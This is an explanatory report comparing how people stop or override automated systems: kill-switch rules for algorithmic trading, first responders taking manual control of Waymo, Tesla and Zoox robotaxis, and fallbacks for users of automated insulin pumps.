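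The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2018), which supervises banks and the largest investment firms, defines a "kill-switch" as any control, manual or automatic, that stops trading or blocks a user's access until someone restarts it by hand. This is close to what disabling means for other products. The PRA expects firms to have a written procedure that describes how to stop and restart trading and what to consider before doing either. Firms also have to decide what happens to outstanding orders, and periodically check that the switch works and how quickly staff can carry out the procedure.

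The PRA expects the procedure to identify who may restart trading, but leaves each firm to decide who may stop it. It makes sense to be stricter about restarting, because a firm can usually recover from stopping unnecessarily for a few minutes. A hasty restart can bring the fault back, as happened on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 when power returned to the electric trim.

### What supervisors have found

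Firms were at first unsure what the EU rules on kill functions required, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *FCA Sets Expectations on Algorithmic Trading* (2018). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, responded with *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018). The report cited Knight to show why firms need a well-understood procedure for installing new code. It also recommended that firms keep an inventory of their algorithms, listing who is approved to operate each one and which controls apply to it, including the kill function.

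Seven years later, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. The FCA read their self-assessments and supporting documents, requested data and met the firms. Its published findings do not mention kill functions, so they do not show whether firms test them or how fast staff can use them. This is a serious gap in the public evidence, since the law requires a yearly test and the results would be simple to report.

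According to the findings, most firms had complete inventories of their algorithms, but some inventories did not name the people approved to operate each one. Some firms had not documented who was responsible for the controls that block or check trades. In an emergency at such a firm, the person who sees the alert may have to work out whom to call. The FCA's public register listed 1,575 people as algorithmic traders in early 2026, according to its *Information on algorithmic traders* (2026), but a colleague needs to know who can stop a particular algorithm immediately.

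It is also doubtful that staff at some firms know when to stop trading. The FCA found that some compliance staff had a weak understanding of the controls and that some self-assessments left out compliance training. But all ten firms had adequate controls for checking orders before they reach the market, and the quality of self-assessments had improved since 2018. The FCA does not say how many firms most of its criticisms apply to, so some may apply to only one or two. It required attestations from two of the ten to make sure that they made progress, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

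Regulators across the EU carried out a similar exercise in 2024, limited to controls on orders before they reach the market. The EU's markets authority, ESMA, reported the results in ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Most firms had such controls, but the way they ran them varied and was not always robust. The briefing is not binding, but several of its points bear on what went wrong at Knight. ESMA expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop. It does not regard an IT department as having the power to challenge a trader independently, and at Knight the technology staff had been left to deal with the incident. A firm that uses another company's algorithm must be able to suspend it without that company's consent. (ESMA adds that AI-based trading does not currently count as high-risk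 under the EU AI Act, whose staff training duties a later section covers.)

The 2024 exercise followed an incident in which someone did stop an algorithm, but late. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but, through a typing error, created an order for $444 billion. According to the FCA, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let the remaining $189 billion through to a trading algorithm. *Citi fined £62mil after UK trader triggered 2022 flash crash* (Free Malaysia Today, 2024) reports that the algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Shares fell across Europe, at one point losing a total of €300 billion in value.

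The trader stopped more than 99% of what had reached the algorithm, partly because the algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, whereas SMARS sent its orders as fast as it could. The trader also knew which order to cancel. The FCA still criticised the bank for having no "hard block" to reject the entire order. It fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed a further £33.9 million.

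### The cost of stopping, and where to set the limit

Stopping an algorithm does not close the positions it has already taken. When SMARS stopped, Knight still held billions of dollars of shares whose prices could move against it. Stopping can also create a risk. Suppose an algorithm has bought one share and placed an order to sell a related one, so that if the whole market fell, gains on the second would offset most of the losses on the first. If the firm cancels the sale before it executes, it still holds the first share but has lost that protection. The EU regulation therefore requires alternative arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions.

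Stopping the software may also harm other traders, because algorithmic firms provide many of the offers to buy and sell on which markets depend. The PRA warns that a firm whose trading stops may fail to meet its contractual obligations. EU firms must be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

A simple calculation shows how sure a firm should be before it stops. Let p be the probability that the unusual trading is a fault, r the loss per minute if it is, d the minutes needed to find out while trading continues, and C the cost of stopping. If stopping prevents further losses, it is the cheaper choice when

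p × r × d > C

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. If staff had needed ten minutes to diagnose the problem, and stopping SMARS had cost $5 million (an invented figure), they should have stopped it as soon as they thought a fault was more than 5% likely. In a real incident, nobody knows the rate of loss at first, and people under pressure are poor at estimating the probability of a fault, so there is a strong reason to agree on limits beforehand.

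ESMA expects firms to base these limits on data, taking into account the type of trading, how easily the shares can be bought and sold, how much prices are moving and how much risk the firm accepts. Traders, risk managers and compliance staff should set them together. Traders may override a "soft block", which warns them that an order is close to a limit, but not a hard block. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as re-entering the order. When real-time monitoring reveals a wider problem, the firm can respond by doing anything from stopping one algorithm in one share to withdrawing from the market completely. Narrower stops disrupt less trading, so staff can use them on weaker evidence, provided they have identified the right algorithm.

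A limit can also be too high to be useful. In 2018 the FCA found that some firms applied the same limits to many clients or strategies, often far above normal trading levels. It warned that if changing a limit is too burdensome, firms will set it too high from the start. Better-run firms let authorised traders adjust some limits within a range agreed with risk managers. Some had alerts at 50% and 80% of a limit, which give staff time to investigate before they have to stop anything.

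If limits are too tight, staff see many false alarms and learn to ignore or bypass them, much as the McCain's captain bypassed the steering computer. ESMA expects firms to count how often each control is triggered and to use those counts when they revise its limit.

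## Robotaxis: police and firefighters who must stop a car they do not own

A police officer who finds a robotaxi blocking the road has no authority over its software, unlike Knight Capital's staff, who had authority over the software they were trying to stop. Robotaxis carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, whereas drivers of privately owned cars with driver assistance must keep watching. Robotaxis belong to companies such as Waymo, which had driverless cars in 11 US cities by July 2026, and the staff who can release the controls may be in another state or country.

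Police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews ("first responders" in the US) are professional users in the sense that their employers can require them to train. But they encounter robotaxis only occasionally, and neither they nor their employers chose the product.

The 737 MAX crews and Knight's staff needed the automation to stop acting. A robotaxi, by contrast, often causes trouble because it has already stopped, perhaps in front of an ambulance, and someone has to move it. Police and firefighters therefore need the fallback, driving by hand, as soon as possible.

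### Waymo's procedure

Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) covers the company's Jaguar I-PACE cars. It has separate instructions for keeping the car still, driving it and cutting its power.

A responder can keep a stationary Waymo car from driving off by opening a door. The car also will not drive itself while it is in Park, while the parking brake is on, or after an airbag has gone off. If the doors are locked, Waymo's staff can unlock them remotely, and a responder who needs to get in immediately can break a window. Waymo tells responders to leave at least one door open until they have turned the car off or cut its 12-volt supply. They should also put chocks under the wheels, because the car can roll whether or not the automation is on.

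Opening a door overrides the automation without disabling it. While the door is open, the car cannot drive itself out of the way, which someone in a hurry may not expect. A responder who opens a door to get in must then either close it again or move the car by hand.

To drive the car, the responder has to disable its autonomous mode, which takes four steps.

1. The responder calls Waymo's hotline, for example by scanning a QR code on one of the front side windows, or presses one of the "disengage" buttons on the steering wheel to start a call inside the car.
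2. The responder gives their identity and asks Waymo's staff to authorise manual mode. A responder who uses the hotline also has to give the car's licence plate or location.
3. The responder follows the staff's instructions and proves their identity if asked.
4. The responder tries to change gear or turn the car on or off. If either works, the car is in manual mode.

Until Waymo's staff authorise manual mode, the start-stop button will not turn the car off, and the gear selector and parking brake do not respond. Someone used to ordinary cars would probably try these controls first. The "disengage" buttons are also misleading, because pressing one only starts a phone call. An officer who has not read the guide could press one, see no change and conclude that it is broken.

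Cutting the power is the last resort and the closest thing to an emergency stop. The responder opens the bonnet, boot and doors, removes a trim panel, cuts a section out of each of two cables, and protects the ends so that they don't spark against metal. There is also a high-voltage disconnect under the rear seat. Cutting the power suits a firefighter who has to cut a passenger out of a wreck, but it is a poor way to clear a road because the car needs 12-volt power to shift out of Park. If responders cannot reach Waymo in an emergency, the guide allows them to move the car by any appropriate means, but warns that this will probably damage its sensors.

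### Quick access and misuse

Waymo makes it much easier to stop the car than to drive it. Similarly, a UK rule requires trading firms to name who may restart an algorithm but lets them decide who may stop it. A stranger who stops a robotaxi without good reason usually causes only an obstruction. Activists did this in 2023 by placing traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). But if anyone could release the controls by pressing a button in the car, a stranger could drive it away, possibly with a passenger inside.

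Waymo's staff therefore have a good reason to check who is asking. But the check delays every genuine responder, and the procedure works only if someone answers the phone. Remote authorisation is least dependable when a single event stops many cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out the traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. The city's dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive in person.

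The number of staff limits how many calls they can take. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, Waymo has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Half work in Arizona or Michigan and half in the Philippines. They mostly respond to requests from the car's software and do not drive the car directly. The most experienced belong to a US-based team that handles police encounters, collisions and towing. US Senator Edward Markey, who investigated the industry, told the road safety regulator that companies' policies and qualifications for such staff "vary widely" (Markey (2026)).

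### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025) describes an identity check for its Model Y robotaxis. The responder first asks Tesla's staff to move the car remotely. If they cannot, a responder in uniform can hold a badge or official identification up to a camera on the pillar between the doors, and the staff then release the controls. Although a badge can be forged, this check is quicker than answering questions over a loudspeaker.

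Tesla also tells responders who cannot reach its staff to first "cage" the car by placing obstacles visible to its cameras in front of it, behind it and at its sides. Opening a door or unbuckling a passenger's seatbelt makes the car leave autonomous mode and park. Tesla recommends keeping a door open so that the car does not re-engage the mode, and waiting for its staff to confirm that the mode is disabled before doing anything significant to the car. To disable the car completely, responders cut a section out of a special wire loop under the bonnet.

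Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel, so a police officer cannot drive it. According to Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), only the company's own staff can disengage autonomous mode, either remotely or at the scene. If the vehicle cannot move under its own power, responders have to tow it, using chocks, straps, a winch and a wheeled skate under each tyre. It weighs 2,650 kilograms. If no Zoox staff are there, a vehicle with push bumpers can push it aside, at some risk to its sensors. The design prevents a stranger from driving the robotaxi away, but a lone officer whose vehicle lacks push bumpers has no way to move it without help.

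| | Waymo Jaguar | Tesla Model Y | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check before manual driving | Questions, and proof if staff ask for it | Badge shown to a camera | None, as manual driving is impossible |
| Sign that autonomous mode is off | Gears or power button respond | Hazard lights flash at about twice the usual rate, and the screen shows no blue wheel icon | Indicator lamps are orange, purple or unlit, not green |
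| Moving a car that will not move itself | Responder drives it | Tesla staff move it, or responder drives it | Responders tow or push it |

The differences make it harder for responders to apply what they have learned about one company's cars to another's. On a Waymo, flashing hazard lights can mean the car has pulled over or been stationary for a long time. On a Tesla, hazard lights flashing at the normal rate can mean the car is picking up a passenger and is still in autonomous mode, so an officer has to judge the flashing rate to know whether that mode is off. Tesla warns that a motionless car may still be in autonomous mode even if it shows no visible sign of it.

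In February 2026, the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed 18 plans from 16 companies. No officer is likely to remember them all. A standard signal that autonomous mode is off and a standard way to request control would probably help more than a longer course on each model.

### Austin, March 2026

Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman in Austin's nightlife district killed three people and injured 15. A Waymo picking up a passenger nearby tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways in front of an ambulance. A bystander filmed it for nearly two minutes, according to approximate timings from Axios.

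| Time in the video | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The car is blocking the ambulance |
| About 0:30 | A police officer arrives and scans the QR code with a mobile phone |
| About 1:00 | The officer gets into the driver's seat |
| Just under 2:00 | The officer has disengaged the system and is driving the car to a parking garage |

The officer needed about 90 seconds, roughly 30 to get in and nearly 60 to disengage the system and drive off. The whole episode lasted less than three minutes, according to Waymo.

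This is close to a best case. The officer knew about the QR code, Waymo's staff answered promptly, and the car worked normally once it was in manual mode. Companies have tested self-driving cars in Austin since the mid-2010s, and the city's emergency services train their staff to deal with them. A local transport campaigner told The Texas Tribune (2026) that four years earlier, police had no way to get into such a car and move it. More practice might have saved the officer a few seconds, but much of the remaining time depended on the person on the other end of the call.

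Even so, 90 seconds is a long time to hold up an ambulance, and the driver gave up waiting and took another route. The head of the county's emergency medical service said in CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* that crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the obstruction had affected any patient. The service had other crews and another road, but on a street with only one way in, the same procedure could have delayed a patient's care by a minute and a half.

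### Dallas, May 2026

On 28 May 2026 a gas explosion and fire at an apartment complex in Dallas killed three people. Jonathan Banda, a Dallas County deputy constable, was on his way to the fire when he found an empty Waymo standing sideways in a street. KERA News, which verified the body camera video, reported in *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026) that Banda repeatedly told the car to go forward and reached inside to grab the steering wheel. Waymo's cars can respond to some directions from officers, but neither action is part of the procedure for taking control.

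Banda then pressed a button for rider support, according to FOX 4's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*. A remote assistant answered, asked him to wait, and more than 30 seconds later told him that the system seemed to have an issue. Banda offered to move the car himself, but the assistant first wanted his agency and badge number. The encounter took about three and a half minutes, more than twice as long as the officer's in Austin.

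The evidence that Banda did not know what to do is mostly indirect. Guessing Headlights' *A Dallas Deputy Constable Had to Physically Drive a Leaderless Waymo*, an article on a motoring website, attributes the statement to him but does not quote his words. A press release from Witherite Law Group, a personal injury firm that campaigns against Waymo, does quote him. He said that he "was not aware that Waymo provided any training" for first responders, and that he had no idea how many questions he would have to answer before the door unlocked. The firm has an interest in making Waymo look bad, but the video supports him, since someone who knew the procedure would hardly have begun by talking to the car. (In the press release he also describes scanning a QR code, which neither KERA nor FOX 4 mentions.)

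Training alone would not have removed most of the delay. According to Guessing Headlights, Banda waited more than a minute for Waymo to answer, then another two minutes and eight seconds before he had control of the car. A trained deputy might have called sooner and given a badge number without being asked, but about 60% of that time came after Waymo answered, while the assistant dealt with a technical problem and then checked Banda's identity.

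Waymo replied that the car was making a three-point turn to leave the area and had paused for other traffic, which continued to pass unimpeded. Banda said it was blocking more than half of the road. Both may be true, because a gap wide enough for a car can be too narrow for a fire engine. Banda told FOX 4 that as Waymo released the car to him, another engine was coming down the street with hoses the firefighters needed.

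The contrast with Austin suggests that local preparation matters. Waymo had brought its cars to Dallas only the week before the Austin shooting, and in March the city's emergency officials were still working out how to deal with them. San Antonio, where Waymo arrived the same week, had already trained its police and firefighters and given them quick-reference guidance. Banda also works for the county, so a course for the city's police might not have reached him. Still, these are only two incidents, with different technical faults, so they cannot show how much of the difference was due to training.

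### What the training covers

Waymo has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person at over 150 agencies, according to its page for first responders. In 2024 the totals were 15,000 responders and 75 agencies. The company's outreach team, led by a retired California Highway Patrol commander, gives officers hands-on sessions with the cars before Waymo opens a service to the public.

In December 2025 Waymo added a free online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents the states' highway safety offices. The course has three modules (GHSA, 2025). The first introduces the cars and how they respond to emergency vehicles, the second covers how to approach and interact with the cars, and the third covers freeing passengers and disconnecting the battery. Participants work at their own pace and receive a certificate if they pass a quiz.

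An online course can reach people like Banda whose agencies Waymo has not visited. It is also easy to repeat, which matters for a procedure that an officer may need once in several years. But a quiz mainly tests what people remember in calm conditions. The sailors on the USS John S. McCain could have correctly answered a question about where the red button was. A responder at a fire has to find the QR code, talk to a stranger through a loudspeaker and work out whether the gears have been released, while watching for traffic.

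In the best-known outside review, the testing company TÜV SÜD assessed Waymo's first responder programme in 2024 and found it consistent with the industry's guidelines, according to Waymo's account. The assessors also took part in tests on a closed course, which confirmed that the car could recognise officers' instructions and handle an active accident scene. The tests did not assess the performance of the people Waymo had trained.

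Headcounts and certificates do not measure what trainees can do afterwards. In a simple test, researchers could park a robotaxi across a yard and ask officers, without warning, to move it. They could compare officers who had trained six months earlier with those who had only a reference card, recording how many succeeded, how long they took, and how much of that time they spent waiting for the company. The waiting time would show whether to spend money on training responders or on hiring remote staff.

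### California's rules

California has gone furthest in regulating these encounters. Its legislature passed a law in 2024 after complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted detailed regulations on 28 April 2026.

Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, whether the calls come through a dedicated phone line or the vehicle's voice link. The person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. This rule would forbid a 53-minute hold like the one in the San Francisco power cut. But it limits only the time until someone answers, and in Dallas most of the delay came after that. A limit on the time until the responder has control would also cover the identity check.

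California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also lists access to manual override systems among the new requirements. The Assembly's paper describes a narrower requirement, which applies only if the vehicle has an override system. The company must then explain how to immobilise the vehicle with it, and its remote staff must help responders use it. A company could apparently avoid these duties by building a vehicle without such a system.

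Companies have had to give the police an interaction plan since 2018. They must now update it every year and include more detail, such as how to tell whether the vehicle is in autonomous mode, how to disconnect its power, and how to drive or remove it. An officer who trained on an old version may not know that there is a new one. The regulations also add training requirements for dealing with first responders. Remote assistants must be trained and certified, and able to immobilise a vehicle and follow a responder's instructions.

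Local emergency officials can now declare an area closed to robotaxis, and companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message. One message can clear a whole neighbourhood, which could spare responders from dealing with individual cars. However, it may come too late in the first two minutes of an emergency, as it would have in Austin, and it will not help with a car that is stuck.

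The state will also collect better evidence about driverless cars that stop in traffic lanes. Until now, according to the Assembly's paper, the DMV had learned of these stops only from social media and the news. When a person has to drive or retrieve the stopped car, the company must report how long it stood there, what people tried before someone took over, and whether it was in the way of an emergency vehicle. If the DMV publishes these reports, researchers could compare companies and see whether delays are getting shorter.

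Police can send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no specified penalty. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, operating area and hours. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke the company's permit.

### Texas and the federal regulator

Texas has lighter rules, which became enforceable on 28 May 2026, the day of the Dallas explosion. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' information sheet for police, *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), lists the requirements for commercial operators. They need the department's authorisation, insurance, registration, a recording device and vehicles that can obey traffic law, and they must file a plan for first responders with the state's Department of Public Safety. The list includes no deadline for answering a call or releasing a car.

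The Texas department can act against an authorised company only if its vehicle is operating in a way that could cause serious bodily injury. A car that delays an ambulance might meet this test if the delay endangers a patient's life, but an ordinary obstruction probably would not. Cities cannot make their own rules for such cases, because Texas has barred them from regulating self-driving cars since 2017.

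NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, wrote an open letter to developers on 8 July 2026 describing "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Some had driven into active emergency scenes, some had blocked ambulances and firefighters, and some had failed to recognise flares, smoke or traffic cones. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". He promised to meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

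In the letter, NHTSA makes the companies responsible for improving their cars. This is the right priority, because a car that recognises an emergency and keeps clear does so whether or not the nearest officer has taken a course. But NHTSA set no standard for how quickly a responder must be able to take control when the car fails, though it was working on federal guidance and performance standards at the time. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) noted that the letter named no companies, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) described Waymo as the obvious target. NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation into the problem by mid-July.

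Waymo declined to comment to Axios. Live in the Future's *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week* reports that a company spokesperson responded to the letter by pointing out that its cars meet active emergency vehicles about 50,000 times a week in California alone. The published incidents are a small fraction of all encounters, but even rare failures matter at this volume. If one encounter in 10,000 went wrong, responders in California would have to deal with five failures a week.

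Officials from Austin and San Francisco told federal regulators in a private meeting that Waymo's behaviour around emergencies had worsened after an earlier improvement, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*. On 14 September 2026, an empty Waymo got in the way of an Austin fire engine trying to enter a hotel driveway, and a human supervisor had to intervene (AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck*).

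In November California used its power to restrict where a company's cars may drive and ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the order followed what Waymo called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101. The state kept the cars away from a setting they had handled badly instead of leaving people on the road to stop them one at a time.

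### What passengers can do

Passengers, who are lay users, may also need to stop a robotaxi. A lawyer from Witherite's firm told CBS News that a Waymo in Atlanta had driven past emergency vehicles into an active crime scene with a passenger on board. In 2026, Waymo recalled its fleet of nearly 3,800 cars over a software defect that could let them drive into floodwater. In either situation, the passenger could notice the danger before the company's staff did.

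Passengers and police officers usually want different things. Passengers do not need to drive the car, so they have no use for manual mode. They need it to stop in a safe place and let them out so they can walk away or find another ride. Stopping immediately makes sense if the car is heading into water, but on a motorway it could leave the passenger stationary in fast traffic. Instructions for passengers should therefore distinguish between having the car pull over and stopping it at once.

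The companies' plans for responders mention several controls within a passenger's reach. In a Tesla, touching the Support icon on the front or rear screen opens a voice link to staff. Unbuckling a seatbelt or opening a door makes the car leave autonomous mode and park. Tesla lists both as ways for responders to immobilise a car, but they would make poor emergency controls for a passenger. Few people would guess that unbuckling a seatbelt stops the car, and someone who does so while it is moving loses the belt's protection just when the car may brake. A passenger who unbuckles to reach for a bag could also stop the car by accident.

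Zoox passengers can open the doors with a touchscreen once the vehicle has stopped. After a collision the screen may not work, and they may have to use an emergency release handle to the right of the doors. They pull it up through 90 degrees and, if the power has failed, hold it there while they drag the right-hand door open. A red light near the handle flashes after a crash to help passengers find it, but they still have to work out how to use it, possibly in the dark or in smoke.

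A Waymo passenger can press a button to speak to rider support, as Banda did from outside the car. An open door will keep a stopped car from driving off. Since 2018, California has required driverless test vehicles to have a voice link between passengers and remote staff. But the state's new 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency officials, not from passengers.

Airlines give a short briefing before every flight for passengers who have never used an emergency exit. A robotaxi company can do the same on the car's screen while the passenger fastens the seatbelt. The passenger needs to know how to make the car pull over, how to reach a person, and how to open the door if the screen goes dark.

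## Automated insulin pumps: patients and hospital staff

People with type 1 diabetes who wear an automated insulin pump are lay users, like robotaxi passengers, but they get far more training. Clinic staff or the manufacturer's trainers show them how the pump works before they start using it, and advise them to keep an insulin pen in case it fails. If they go into hospital, the nurses and doctors treating them may never have used such a pump.

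In type 1 diabetes the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the cells. With too much insulin, blood glucose falls too low (hypoglycaemia), and the person may become confused or lose consciousness. With too little, blood glucose rises and the body breaks down fat instead, producing acids called ketones. A dangerous build-up of these acids, called ketoacidosis, can be fatal. A user who stops a pump that is delivering too much insulin therefore has only a few hours to arrange another supply.

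### How the system sets a dose

A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and sends each reading to a dosing algorithm, which runs on the pump or on a phone. The algorithm predicts future glucose levels and sets the insulin dose. The pump pushes the insulin through a cannula, a thin tube that ends just under the skin.

Between meals, most insulin is delivered as a slow background flow. A single larger dose is called a bolus. *Diabetes and technology*, an update for general physicians, explains that in a "hybrid closed-loop" system, the algorithm adjusts the background flow, but the user still has to request a bolus when eating. A newer option needs no meal boluses from the user, according to Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature*.

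Some algorithms also give boluses of their own. Control-IQ+, from the US company Tandem Diabetes Care, does so when it predicts a glucose level above 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). According to Dexcom's *Connect with the Tandem Mobi system*, it works out the dose that would bring glucose down to 110 and delivers 60% of it. Leaving aside insulin that is still working from earlier doses, this is

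bolus = 0.6 × (G − 110) / F

Here G is the predicted glucose level and F is how much one unit of insulin lowers that person's glucose. If G is 260 and F is 50, the full correction is 3 units and the pump delivers 1.8 units.

Users can turn off the algorithm and keep the pump running in manual mode, in which it delivers background insulin at preset rates, plus any bolus the user requests. This is a serious decision because hybrid systems control glucose better than a pump alone and reduce the risk of hypoglycaemia, according to *Diabetes and technology*. Close Concerns' *ADA publishes 2026 Standards of Care* reports that the American Diabetes Association now calls automated delivery the preferred system for everyone with type 1 diabetes.

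### When the insulin does not arrive

The main emergency patients must prepare for is a blocked or detached line. Pumps deliver only rapid-acting insulin, so the user has no long-acting insulin in reserve. Ketones can develop within four to six hours of an interruption, according to *Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children and Adolescents; Diagnostic and Therapeutic Pitfalls*. A line that blocks at bedtime can therefore make the user ill before morning.

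As glucose rises, the algorithm increases the insulin dose, but none of it reaches the body. The sensor is right, unlike in the MCAS accidents, but the algorithm's record of the insulin it has delivered is wrong. Manual mode does not solve the problem, because the programmed dose goes through the same line. The user needs to inject insulin with a pen or syringe.

Users who inject insulin still need to leave automated mode, because the algorithm has no record of the injection. Glucose stays high for a while after an injection, so once a new infusion line is in place, the algorithm may respond to the high reading with a second dose. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi System with Control-IQ+ Technology* warns against injecting insulin while using the pump, because the system can then deliver too much and cause severe hypoglycaemia.

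The full response takes several steps:

1. The user switches the pump to manual mode and tests for ketones in the blood or urine.
2. The user injects rapid-acting insulin, in the dose that their own treatment plan sets for raised ketones.
3. The user replaces the cannula and tubing and checks the pump for other faults.
4. The user tests again, and gets medical help immediately if glucose or ketones are still high.
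5. The user returns to automated mode once the injected insulin has had time to act.

Other faults call for different fallbacks, and a patient who has learned only one of them may use it for the wrong fault.

| Fault | What the user switches off | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sensor reading or faulty algorithm | Automated mode | The pump's programmed rates, with a finger-prick meter |
| Blocked, detached or leaking line | Automated mode, while replacing the line | Injections of rapid-acting insulin |
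| Broken pump | The whole pump | Injections of rapid-acting and long-acting insulin |

Pumps sound an alarm when they detect a blockage, but users cannot rely on it completely, because insulin still flows through a leaking line and the alarm may not go off. In 2026 the pump maker Insulet warned users of a tear in the cannula that could let insulin escape. According to Fierce Biotech's *Insulet issues voluntary correction for Omnipod devices in leaky insulin fault*, the warning covered about 7 million disposable pumps, and Insulet knew of 24 serious adverse events.

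The alarm can also go off when nothing is wrong. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps because of false blockage alarms. Each alarm suspends insulin until the user acknowledges it and resumes delivery. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). The user has to restart the pump after a false alarm, but a real blockage requires a new line. Someone who has cleared a dozen false alarms may well clear a genuine one without checking. The captain of the USS John S. McCain similarly came to distrust a steering system after months of false alarms.

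### What patients learn, and from whom

Before starting on a pump, patients learn to manage insulin, count the carbohydrate in their meals and deal with faults. In *Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology*, the European and American diabetes associations recommend that health professionals provide this education and fit it to the technology. The associations also call for extra support for people who cannot read, since most health information requires a fairly high reading level.

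Manufacturers and clinics share the training of new users. In Britain, the Diabetes Technology Network (DTN UK) has issued a statement on how to divide it. The network expects clinic staff to maintain their competence through device training and to assess their knowledge of the technology every year.

The people who teach patients also need practice. In *Expert panel opinion on the optimal educational pathway for diabetes educators*, all 11 experts agreed that educators for the MiniMed 780G system need at least two sessions with real patients, and more if their mentor thinks they need them. In one suggested format, the trainee watches a full session, helps teach the next, and then runs one under supervision.

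How long patients spend in training depends on the clinic and the device, and there is little evidence on how much is enough. For *What training and support do people need to make optimal use*, Lawton, Kyle and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 adults who had used a Tandem system for six to 12 months. The researchers point out that most guidance on training has come from clinicians' opinions, not users' experience.

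Tandem also states that its pump is only for people who are able and willing to follow the instructions, show that they can count carbohydrates, keep up their self-care skills and see a health professional regularly. Users must also be able to see or hear the alarms. Carmakers set no comparable conditions for buyers of automated cars, but such conditions work only if someone checks them after the first few weeks.

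### Back-up plans and supplies

Guidelines recommend that users carry a back-up device for injections and learn to monitor ketones, according to *Continuous glucose monitoring, automated insulin delivery, and remote care in adolescents*. To find out whether users are prepared for an emergency, researchers have to ask them what they would do or watch them do it.

For *Ketosis Home Management in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes in Germany* (2026), Eisenhofer, Neininger and colleagues recruited 61 adolescents with type 1 diabetes and 79 caregivers of younger children at a clinic in Leipzig. A pharmacist described a developing case of raised ketones, asked participants what they would do, and compared their answers with ten steps from the guidelines. In everyday treatment, 25 of the adolescents and 46 of the caregivers dealt with a pump.

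| | Adolescents | Caregivers |
|---|---|---|
| Steps mentioned, out of ten (median) | 4 | 5 |
| Pump users who would switch to a pen or syringe | 7 of 25 | 14 of 46 |
| Pump users who would check for a fault | 3 of 25 | 22 of 46 |
| Never test for ketones | 20 of 61 | 9 of 79 |
| Did not mention getting medical help | 41 of 61 | 36 of 79 |

Fifty of the 71 pump users did not mention the step that gets insulin into the body when the line has failed. Some might have remembered it in a real emergency, with the pump's alarm sounding. The clinic also does not expect adolescents to manage raised ketones alone. Even so, the participants had rated their competence as good to very good, and few wanted more training.

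The researchers then asked participants to demonstrate what they had described. Participants made at least one error in 83 of 85 demonstrations with a dummy insulin pen. Some errors could have reduced how much insulin the body absorbed, but the count doesn't separate these from less serious ones. The median was two errors both for people who used a pen every day and for pump users who would need one only in an emergency. Daily use had apparently not corrected people's mistakes, perhaps because nobody had watched them inject since their first lessons.

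Supplies were also a problem, more for testing than for treatment. Of the 109 households that said they would test urine for ketones, 47 had usable test strips. In the rest, the strips had expired, had been open too long or were missing, or the family gave no information. Of the 73 households that gave information about their insulin cartridges, 70 had usable ones.

The clinic had given families a written plan for managing ketones. The 30 participants who consulted it mentioned a median of five steps, compared with four among the others. The difference is small, and people who consult a plan may be better prepared anyway. A written plan costs almost nothing, but most participants did not think of using it. Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend repeated hands-on training with simulated cases.

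### Testing the instructions on 15 people

Manufacturers have to consider such errors before they can sell a pump. In its guidance on human factors, the FDA asks them to identify critical tasks, which are those that could cause serious harm if a user performs them wrongly or skips them. For a pump, responding to a blockage alarm is an example. The manufacturer then runs a validation test, usually in simulated conditions, with the finished device, its instructions and the same training that customers will get.

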